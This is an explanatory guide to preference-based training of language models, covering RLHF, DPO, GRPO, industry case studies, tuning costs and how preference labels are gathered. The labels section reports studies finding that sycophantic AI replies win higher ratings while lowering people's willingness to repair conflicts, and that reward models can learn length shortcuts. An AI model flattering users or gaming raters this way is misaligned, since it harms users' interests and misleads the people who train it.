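# Preference-Based Alignment of Language Models in Practice: Data, Settings, Evaluation and Release

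## What preference-based alignment is and how it is trained

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. A person or another model makes these judgements, and training on many thousands of them makes the model more likely to write the kind of response that was preferred. Developers use it for qualities that are easier to recognise than to define with rules, such as whether an answer has the right tone or whether a refusal makes sense. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's InstructGPT established as a standard method in 2022.

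### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text by predicting each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Pretraining fits those predictions to web pages, books and code, usually 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more according to Lambert (2026), *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush" and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

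Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces most of that change in how the model responds. The team collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to raise the probability of every token in those responses. The dataset can be small compared with the pretraining data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 13,000 prompts, for which contractors wrote example answers, were enough for InstructGPT.

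SFT also helps reinforcement learning get started when a model's attempts would otherwise all fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training after pretraining, describes a model that had to write search queries. Before SFT, its queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the same format check and the reward stayed flat. After a short SFT pass over a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed the check and training could begin without any change to the reward function.

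SFT shows the model example responses but no worse ones to compare them with. The SFT objective penalises all departures from the example in much the same way, although some mistakes matter far more than others, as Liu points out in *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, notes on a lecture by Archit Sharma, who co-wrote the paper on direct preference optimisation (DPO). An open-ended request may also have no single correct answer to imitate. Preference training, the third stage, adds this comparison. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

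Most recipes still put SFT first, but this order isn't required. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant that went into RLHF without SFT on human-written answers, using a step closer to prompting instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek later produced R1-Zero by running reinforcement learning directly on a base model.

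### From comparisons to scores

Raters find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark out of ten. Liu's notes add that absolute marks drift between raters, prompts and even days. Comparisons have a drawback of their own, since a training algorithm needs a number for each response and a comparison gives only an order. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of A beating B depends only on the gap between the scores:

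P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A score 1 point higher gives A a 73% chance, and a score 2 points higher gives it 88%.

A reward model is a network that learns to produce these scores. Teams commonly start from the SFT model and swap its final layer for one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises, over all preference pairs,

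loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

with natural logarithms throughout. If the reward model puts the chosen response 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.313. If it puts the chosen response 1 point behind, the loss is 1.313, so confident mistakes cost the most. Ouyang and colleagues got more pairs out of each labelling session by asking people to rank between four and nine responses to one prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons.

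Reward model scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. A reward model also gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It combines the judgments of raters who disagree into one scale, and it can fail badly on responses unlike those in its comparison data.

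### Online reinforcement learning

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the language model to write responses that score highly. Left alone, this would push the model towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. So the objective subtracts a charge for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

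The KL divergence here is the average, over responses that the trained model writes, of the log-probability the trained model gives the response minus the log-probability the reference model gives it. The setting β (beta) multiplies this divergence to give the penalty subtracted from the reward. Suppose a response has a reward of 2 and its log-probability has risen by 5 relative to the reference model. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 and the response scores 1.5. At β = 1 the penalty is 5 and the score is −3, so raising the response's probability that far is no longer worthwhile. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty is meant to keep the model near the text on which the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

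Training repeats a loop in which the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make better-scoring responses more likely. Most training of this kind uses one of two algorithms. Both use the advantage, which is how much better a response did than expected.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected result, and it caps each update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, divide each action's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it, and remove the benefit of pushing this ratio outside a band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Once the ratio for a good token passes 1.2, making that token more likely brings no further benefit. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random controller gets 0 and the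 best run gets 1, the capped version averaged 0.82 and the version with neither the cap nor a penalty on update size averaged −0.39. The cap restrains how far a single update moves the model, while the KL penalty restrains how far the whole run moves it from the reference model. A run can therefore stay within the cap at every step and still end up a long way from where it started.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model, which in PPO is typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. Each response's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts at a problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the success gets an advantage of about 1.7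 and each failure about −0.6. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the update has no direction, which is how the search-query model got stuck.

GRPO saves memory but requires more sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that GRPO often needs far more responses per prompt than PPO because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question with β at 0.04, and its 7-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used 16 responses per prompt.

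### DPO

DPO targets the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known result that, for any reward r, the model that maximises reward minus β times KL has an exact formula.

best model's probability of y = reference probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1 point, the odds in favor of the higher-reward response become 2.7 to 1 when β = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible response to the prompt.

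The trick is to run the formula backwards. Solving for r gives β times the log-probability gain over the reference model, plus a term in Z that is the same for every response to that prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is a prediction of who wins each comparison in terms of quantities that anyone can compute, and training the model to predict the labels well gives the DPO loss:

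loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = (log-probability gain of the chosen response over the reference model) − (the same gain for the rejected response)

Here is one pair worked through. Under the reference model the chosen response has a log-probability of −40.0 and the rejected one −38.0. After some training they stand at −39.4 and −38.4. The chosen response has gained 0.6 and the rejected one has lost 0.4, so Δ = 1. At β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.1) = 0.644, and at β = 1 it is −log σ(1) = 0.313. Other values of Δ fill in the picture:

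| Δ | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.744 | 1.313 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.313 | below 0.001 |

At β = 1, the loss on a pair is close to zero once Δ reaches a few units, and the pair then has little further effect on the model. At β = 0.1, Δ must grow ten times as large for the same drop in loss, so the pair keeps changing the model for much longer. A small β therefore permits more drift, as it does in online RL. The formula can easily suggest the opposite, because β multiplies Δ and seems to set the strength of the preference signal.

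After training, the rejected response in the example is still more likely than the chosen one, with log-probabilities of −38.4 and −39.4. This is possible because the DPO loss measures change relative to the reference model and does not directly measure which response the model would now write. The loss also doesn't depend on how much of the change comes from each response. If the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 3, Δ would still be 1 and the loss would be identical. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, on DPO, shows this in a real run of a small model, where the margin between the responses widened while the log-probability of the chosen ones could still drift down.

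The DPO loss takes four lines of code. Training generates no text, and because the reference model never changes, a team can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Those are small models and narrow tasks by current standards, so the results don't settle how the methods compare at scale, where the main difference is that standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and online RL learns from fresh samples.

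### From InstructGPT to training on checkable answers

Researchers used human comparisons to train game-playing agents in 2017 and first applied RLHF to language models in 2019. In March 2022, InstructGPT established the sequence of SFT, then a reward model, then PPO. Contractors preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This comparison should be read with some care because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, but it persuaded many people that the last stages of training deserved attention.

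Anthropic's paper followed a month later and made the process iterative. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and their assistant roughly every week, then had crowdworkers compare responses from the new assistant. Better models produced better responses, which added comparisons between high-quality responses to the data. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models higher, and a controlled experiment that held the amount of data fixed supported the claim that iteration itself helped.

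DPO came out in May 2023, when many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. According to Lambert, people didn't find data and settings that worked until that autumn, and DPO was then the dominant method for open models through 2024.

Developers have since shifted towards training on tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a final number or running tests on code. This method, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses the check as the reward instead of a learned reward model. The algorithm is often the same as in RLHF, and GRPO is used for both. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates the shift to 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model made large-scale RL central to the recipe. It reports that by 2026 leading recipes train many specialist models and merge them into one. The research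 firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing used for all training after pretraining rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026 (reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). The estimate does not separate out preference training, whose share is probably small.

Recent recipes place preference training quite differently:

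- *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) leaves RLHF out. Every prompt in its RL data has an automatic correctness check, and its developers did not want noise from a learned reward model in the training signal.
- *Rufus-Air* (2026) runs eight stages and puts RLHF last, after RL on reasoning, coding, instruction-following and several kinds of tool use, to improve open-ended answers that no checker can score.
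- *Nemotron 3 Ultra* trains chat and safety in a single RL stage together with mathematics, code and software engineering.

*What Broke & Why* says that developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning. That fits the Mellum 2 case but applies much less well to a consumer chat product, because tone, judgement and the quality of open-ended writing still have no automatic check.

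### CharacterFlywheel

Public accounts of preference training in a live product are rare, and the most detailed comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., March 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social-chat model built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model. The model plays AI characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Meta began development in January 2024, built seven versions before the public launch on 29 July 2024, and deployed the other eight by April 2025. Each version went through SFT, then DPO on a small set of pairs, mainly to fix safety and style problems quickly, and then online RL against a reward model that learned from trained annotators' comparisons. The RL stage first used an online form of DPO and later GRPO. Conversations with each deployed version supplied material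 for the next, much as in Anthropic's weekly cycle, but with millions of ordinary users instead of paid crowdworkers. Meta's goal was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people use the characters, whereas makers of general assistants usually aim for accuracy and helpfulness.

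## When preference training is worth doing

Preference training helps when people can compare responses more easily than they can write a good one or specify what it should contain. Meta's chat characters are close to the ideal case. It is hard to define what makes a conversation with an invented character enjoyable, or to check for it with a program, but an annotator can read two replies and pick the better one. Most complaints about a model's output don't meet this condition, and simpler remedies usually resolve them.

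### What prompting, SFT and automatic checks already fix

If a shop's support assistant writes six-paragraph replies because nobody asked for short ones, a line in the prompt fixes that. If it doesn't know the returns policy, it needs to be given the policy. For missing knowledge, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, recommends retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In an undated letter, *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, he calls this much simpler than further training.

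Training becomes reasonable when the fault is harder to put into words. If the house style has dozens of small conventions and the company has kept thousands of replies by its best agents, SFT can train the model on those examples. If the assistant miscalculates refunds, a program can compute the right amount, and RLVR can use that check as the reward. Preference training suits a fault such as an apology that sounds insincere, because the agents agree on which of two drafts is better, but telling the model to "be warm but not gushing" doesn't produce the better draft.

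Tone can suit either SFT or preference training, depending on whether examples of it already exist. OpenAI's guide to DPO lists chat messages with the right tone among the method's best uses, but Ng's team fine-tuned a model to sound like Ng, whose verbal habits were too many to list in a prompt. A person with years of recorded speech and writing has the examples that SFT needs. A company that wants a voice it has never had can only react to drafts, so preference training fits better.

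Before spending anything on preference training, a team can test whether it is worthwhile by showing a few colleagues thirty pairs of the model's real outputs. If they disagree about which output is better, the pairs give training no consistent direction. If they agree and can explain why in one sentence, that sentence belongs in the prompt. The model also has to write the better kind of response some of the time, because comparing two bad responses only teaches it which one to avoid.

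### A support system that DPO made worse

Customer support also provides a well-documented failure. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that T-Tech runs inside the software its support operators use. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter model reads the last 30 chat messages and a structured description of the screen, then picks the next action, such as clicking a button, filling in a field, sending a message or closing the chat. Action accuracy is the share of steps on which the model's action, including its details, matches the human operator's, with some tolerance for the wording of messages.

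Prompting was not enough here. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the prompted models, matched the operators on 32.9% of steps. The 7-billion-parameter model matched them on 10.3% with a prompt alone and 65.5% after SFT on the operators' logs. The prompted models lacked the company's procedures, which the logs show step by step. The comparison is slightly unfair to prompting, because the team never tried to write all its procedures into prompts and tools, a job it judged enormous.

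In the next stage the model proposed actions and operators accepted or corrected them. Every correction looks like a ready-made preference pair, with the operator's action as the chosen response and the model's as the rejected one. Borovkov and colleagues trained the SFT model further on these pairs, using DPO and a related method called anchored preference optimisation (APO). Both lowered accuracy:

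| Training | Action accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT | 76.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 70.0% |
| SFT, then APO | 68.7% |

They suggest several causes but did not run an experiment to separate them. The pairs came only from moments when an operator stepped in, so training concentrated on difficult cases rather than ordinary ones. Many labels were also misleading. From samples of 9,370 rejections, annotators estimated that the model had made a real error in 43.2%, while 37.2% of the rejected actions were acceptable because the operator had only softened a message, made an optional check or taken another permitted route. The same kind of pair also kept recurring, such as an operator clicking a control where the model had proposed a message. A model can lower its loss on such pairs by clicking more often everywhere, without learning when a click is right.

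When a task has one right action, DPO can also lower its loss without making that action more likely. Suppose the model gives a click, the right action, a probability of 30%, a message 50% and closing the chat 20%. The operator rejects the message and clicks. DPO can lower its loss by cutting the message to 10% and letting closing the chat rise to 60%. The click's log-probability is unchanged and the message's has fallen by ln(0.5/0.1), so Δ is 1.6 and the loss falls, but closing the chat is now the most likely action. The SFT loss on the same correction would not change, because it depends only on the probability of the click. When only one action is right, identifying it rules out all the others, so the rejected action adds little information. Open-ended writing has no single right answer, so a comparison can provide information that an example can't.

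The corrections themselves were useful as SFT data. When the team added 40,000 of them to 170,000 logged actions, accuracy on a test set of previously rejected cases rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary logs was nearly unchanged, at 71.1% compared with 71.3%. The team also used the accept-or-reject labels to train a second model, a critic, which decides whether the system can carry out an action without asking an operator. In a live A/B test, the resulting system, which used no preference training, cut operators' active time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds with no statistically significant change in the quality of support.

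This doesn't rule out DPO for customer support. The paper gives one score per method, so a poor choice of β or learning rate could explain part of the drop. The team also pooled corrections of every kind. Operators accepted 86.7% of the proposed clicks but only 50.8% of the proposed messages, and preferences are the natural signal for wording messages. DPO on message pairs alone might have helped.

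### Dividing a budget between SFT and preference pairs

In some tasks, DPO and SFT are nearly equivalent. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The chosen response was the correct label and the rejected response the wrong one. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps this small may be due to chance.

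The formulas explain the near-tie. Let z be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. With only two labels, the probability of the right one is σ(z), which gives

SFT loss = −log σ(z)

DPO loss, as Feng and Yang write it = −log σ(βz)

Their version of DPO leaves out the reference model, so the two losses differ only by the factor β. Any probability the wrong label loses must go to the right one, so the failure in the click example can't happen. But the pair also gives the model no more information than the right label alone would.

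Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference training. They did more than 1,000 training runs on summarising, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, using 100 to 20,000 examples. Their main models had 7 and 8 billion parameters. Below 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. Above that, larger shares of preference pairs did better. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched 20,000 examples with three quarters used for SFT.

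Skipping SFT altogether hurt results, most clearly in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase even when told to reason step by step, and DPO on 10,000 pairs did not teach it the required format. Raghavendra and colleagues think the worked solutions were too far from anything the base model would write, and DPO penalizes moving that far from the base model. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO improved results on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%. Even so, the best split beat plain SFT only modestly in mathematics. This fits the results from the support system, where tasks with right answers gained least from preference training.

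Preference pairs kept their advantage under most assumptions about label costs, but lost it when an example response was much cheaper than a comparison. The thresholds are less certain for a product team because Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models, while a product team usually starts from a model that already follows instructions and so has less of a cold start to overcome. They also used GPT-4o to judge summaries and helpfulness, so some of the gain on those tasks may reflect GPT-4o's biases as a judge.

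OpenAI's guide and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* both recommend SFT on the chosen responses from the preference data, followed by preference training. Raghavendra and colleagues, however, used separate prompts for the two stages because reusing them had given worse results in early experiments. They report no figures, so a team with plenty of data should probably separate the prompts, and a team with less could try both approaches.

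### Who can still do it

Uploading preference pairs to OpenAI used to be one of the simplest ways to run DPO on a strong commercial model. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, including DPO. Organisations that had never run a tuning job lost access that day, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will run until OpenAI shuts down the base models.

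That second condition leaves few options. OpenAI offered DPO only for the GPT-4.1 family, and only for text and single-turn conversations. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest member, and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including their tuned versions. A model tuned on the last permitted day will work for about eight days, unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI sells in some cases.

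Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, saying that models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors, prompting has become cheaper and faster, and fewer uses require tuning. This is a good argument when a prompt can supply the missing instructions, but a weaker one when nobody can state the preference. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer describes tuning GPT-4.1 to give a character a consistent personality because a prompt and retrieval were not enough. This is only one anecdote, but OpenAI's guide recommended DPO for this kind of work.

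Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Foundry, on a different timetable. In February 2026 it published a guide to DPO for Foundry. Microsoft (2026) set out a schedule that month under which tuning of GPT-4.1 ends when the base model retires, and tuned versions run for one more year. By June Microsoft had scheduled that retirement for 14 October 2026, so existing tuned models would run until October 2027. In May it opened reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to approved customers, but that method learns from graded outputs instead of preference pairs.

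Google is the clearest remaining option among the large model developers. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its sample code and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The service accepts only text. It trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the main model unchanged. Customers can adjust the number of passes over the data, the adapter size, the learning rate and β, which has a recommended range of 0.01 to 0.5. Google Cloud bills the prompt once for each of the two responses, so a pair with a 1,000-token prompt and two 300-token responses counts as 2,600 tokens. Sawers also lists Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock as available for managed tuning, but doesn't say whether that service accepts preference pairs.

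Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, let a team choose its own training method. Hosted services can manage the machines. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes one from the cloud company Crusoe, where a customer picks an open model, uploads data, pays while the model keeps improving and downloads the finished weights. A team that wants DPO should check that such a service trains on preference pairs and not only on example responses. Small teams can still train on this scale, although Lambert warned in November 2026 that complete, frontier-level recipes are becoming less accessible because of their cost.

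### What a tuned model costs to own

Hosting a fine-tuned model costs far more than training it. *You probably don't want to fine-tune* (2026), a blog post from September, puts the cost of training at a few dollars for a small adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,000 examples, and a few hundred dollars for a larger job. Renting one H100, a standard data-centre GPU, for a full year costs about $44,000.

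The post compares that with sending the same traffic to Anthropic's Sonnet 5, assuming a coding agent whose tokens are 90% cached input, 9% fresh input and 1% output. At Sonnet's prices a million such tokens cost 46 cents, so $44,000 buys about 96 billion tokens. A team would have to serve 182,000 tokens a minute around the clock to break even. With 90% fresh input, 10% output and no caching, a million tokens would cost $2.80 and the break-even rate would fall to about 30,000 a minute. The calculation applies to weights that a team hosts itself. Paying someone else by the token to host them is hard to arrange, since Together AI announced such a service in 2024 but later withdrew it.

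The post also argues against tuning more broadly, because a first version takes skilled people several weeks and soon falls behind. Real user data needs consent, and synthetic data is narrower than real life. For example, many models, when asked for a story, write about a lighthouse keeper named Elias Thorne. If a small model beats the best commercial ones on its owner's benchmark, that is mostly a reason to doubt the benchmark, because it is easier to raise one score than to preserve the model's general abilities. Ng is less critical of tuning, but estimates that perhaps 75% of the teams Ng sees fine-tuning could get good results with simpler techniques.

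Doubt about benchmarks is a sound default, but the T-Tech system is an exception. Its small model beat Gemini 3 Pro by a wide margin offline, and a live A/B test then confirmed a saving. T-Tech had a narrow task, heavy traffic and logs of people doing the job, and according to the post itself, tuning can make sense for very high volumes.

Tuning is a recurring expense because providers retire models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but a replacement that customers can tune may not exist by then. No Gemini 3 model supported supervised tuning when a customer running tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production asked Google, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, what to do about the model's shutdown on 17 June 2026. Teams that own open weights have no such deadline, but they still have reason to switch as newer models improve.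 According to the September post, no model under 35 billion parameters could finish a simple coding task even once in ten tries in late 2025, but by September 2026 an 8-billion-parameter model finished it eight times out of ten. Each switch means choosing settings and testing the result again. The old preference pairs can be reused, but their rejected responses show the previous model's mistakes, and the new model may make different ones.

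## Preference labels: what they record, who gives them and what they cost

A preference label is one judge's choice between two responses to the same prompt, under given instructions. The judge can be an employee, a paid annotator, a subject expert or another language model. The instructions matter as much as the judge. A support agent may pick the longer reply when asked which is more thorough, but the shorter one when asked which a customer would read to the end. Both choices are honest, but a training file often stores only the winner, without the question.

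### What a label leaves out

A label records which response the annotator preferred, but not whether that response is correct. If two replies quote the wrong refund period, an annotator can still prefer the politer one. An annotator who doesn't know the refund period may prefer a wrong reply to a correct one.

A label also doesn't record whether the response helped the reader. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people imagined being in a conflict and reacted to an AI's reply. Sycophantic replies, which take the user's side, scored 0.63 points higher on quality and 0.82 points higher on willingness to return, but they lowered people's stated likelihood of repairing the conflict by 1.34 points. A judge who picks the reply that feels better would therefore often pick the one that makes people less likely to repair the conflict.

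Satisfaction in real use can diverge from welfare in the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them, for instance by replacing their own judgement, than to conversations in general. This is only a correlation, and a user's thumbs-up is a different signal from an annotator's comparison, but it is a reason not to treat approval as proof of benefit.

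Teams also differ on whose judgement the label is supposed to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possibilities. Under "extension", annotators try to choose as the designers would. Under "evidence", they help the designers find something out, such as whether a statement is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Under "authority", a representative group of people has the right to decide, and the designers agree to accept its decision.

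The labels for OpenAI's InstructGPT were a clear extension of its developers' preferences. The developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned down labeling applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The labels for Anthropic's 2022 assistant were closer to evidence of what the labelers themselves preferred, because the crowdworkers mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and the developers did not filter them by agreement.

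A company that wants replies in its house style should test annotators against its own answers and overrule them when they get the style wrong. If it wants to know what customers find rude, removing annotators who disagree with the company would discard the information it is paying for. Coyne recommends splitting a task into dimensions and handling each separately. For a support assistant, that could mean asking specialists about accuracy, trained staff about policy and a sample of customers about tone.

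### Collecting labels step by step

**Choosing prompts.** Prompts should resemble what the model will face, but a plain random sample of traffic contains many near-copies. For Meta's chat characters, Nie and colleagues removed conversations with privacy or safety problems, then grouped the rest by meaning and dropped near-duplicates. They required at least 10% of the samples to be the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter. They also capped each character at 3% of the samples, since a few famous characters could otherwise dominate the labels.

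**Writing guidelines.** Good guidelines define vague words such as "helpful" for the task at hand. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as something the user can act on, so annotators can disagree even if each is consistent. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA with more than 40,000 labelled pairs. For coding pairs, annotators had to check that the code had enough comments and followed established style, and for multilingual pairs they had to penalise replies in the wrong language. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

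They also had to justify each choice in one or two sentences. Written reasons help a team find misunderstandings, but they are weaker evidence of why someone chose a response. For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators mentioned style in only 5.9% of their justifications, and cites this as a sign that guidance to focus on substance had worked. But people may not know what swayed them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare AI responses and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and one praised a reply that called Lucifer a planet as "specific and accurate". The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they never made. It doesn't show that the original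 choices were random, because participants made those before the swap.

**Calibrating annotators.** Annotators usually disagree a lot at the start. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators scored single responses instead of comparing two. The researchers worked through edge cases with the annotation vendor, such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. At least two people then reviewed each annotation. Agreement on helpfulness started low and rose to 0.706, where 1 is perfect.

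Annotators can also pick up habits from calibration. In HelpSteer3, most annotators worked through Scale AI and tended to call one response clearly "better". Those who labelled the multilingual pairs worked through another company, Translated, and more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained people differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality. A team that changes vendor halfway through a project should have both vendors label some of the same pairs.

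**Static or live comparison.** In static annotation, people read a finished conversation and compare two candidate replies to its last message. In live annotation, they talk to the model themselves and compare two replies at every turn. Nie and colleagues used both. Static annotation lets a team label real users' conversations, while live annotation lets annotators probe the model for weaknesses. In one live task, annotators mildly challenged the model to see whether it stayed in character, marked any reply that broke the character's description, and wrote a new reply if both failed.

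Live labels are harder to predict than static ones. Meta's last reported reward model, trained on all the batches, agreed with 74.6% of static labels and 65.0% of live ones. Live labels may be noisier, or live conversations may vary more, but these figures don't show which.

**Ties.** If a form offers only A or B, an annotator who sees no difference has to guess, and training treats the guess like any other preference. HelpSteer3 used six grades, from "response 1 is much better" (−3) to "response 2 is much better" (+3), with no zero, plus an option for when neither response was valid. Three to five annotators graded each pair. NVIDIA dropped pairs that any annotator had marked as invalid, kept the three scores closest to one another, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. Otherwise, it averaged the three scores and rounded the result.

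If the three scores are −1, +1 and +1, the average is 0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair is a tie even though two of the three annotators preferred response 2. A majority vote would have recorded a win for response 2. NVIDIA published the ties but left them out when it trained reward models, which is sensible because a slight 2–1 preference is weak evidence of which response is better.

If annotators even slightly prefer longer replies, a reward model can score well by learning little besides length. Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emoji. They also tracked how often features such as the phrase "I feel like" appeared in chosen and rejected responses, to spot new shortcuts.

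Wu's results suggest that this matters more when labels are poor. With clean labels, the correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16. After Wu swapped half of the labels, which left the model no preference information to learn from, the correlation was 0.39. However, if customers do want shorter replies, filtering out every pair with a large difference in length removes the evidence of that preference.

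### Agreement and label noise

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. This can look impressive by luck, since two people who flip coins agree half the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 71% of pairs and each picks the first response half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ = 0.21 / 0.50 = 0.42. If both instead pick the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and the same 71% gives a κ of only 0.03 / 0.32 ≈ 0.09.

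Two judges can have similar raw agreement with experts but differ once chance agreement is accounted for. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared language models with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their κ values were 0.44 and 0.27. Much of Gemini's agreement would be expected by chance, given its overall tendency to favor certain labels.

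For graded labels, developers often use a weighted κ, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. HelpSteer3 has a weighted κ of 0.89, but NVIDIA calculated it after discarding the outlying scores and the most disputed pairs, so it doesn't measure annotators' initial agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculated weighted κ on two other datasets without that cleaning and got 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2's scores. Annotators had diverging preferences on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs. Teams that report κ should state what data they removed first.

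Low agreement is a problem when annotators are supposed to apply one standard, but if the labels are meant to show the range of customers' tastes, disagreement is part of what they should record.

### What extra labels buy

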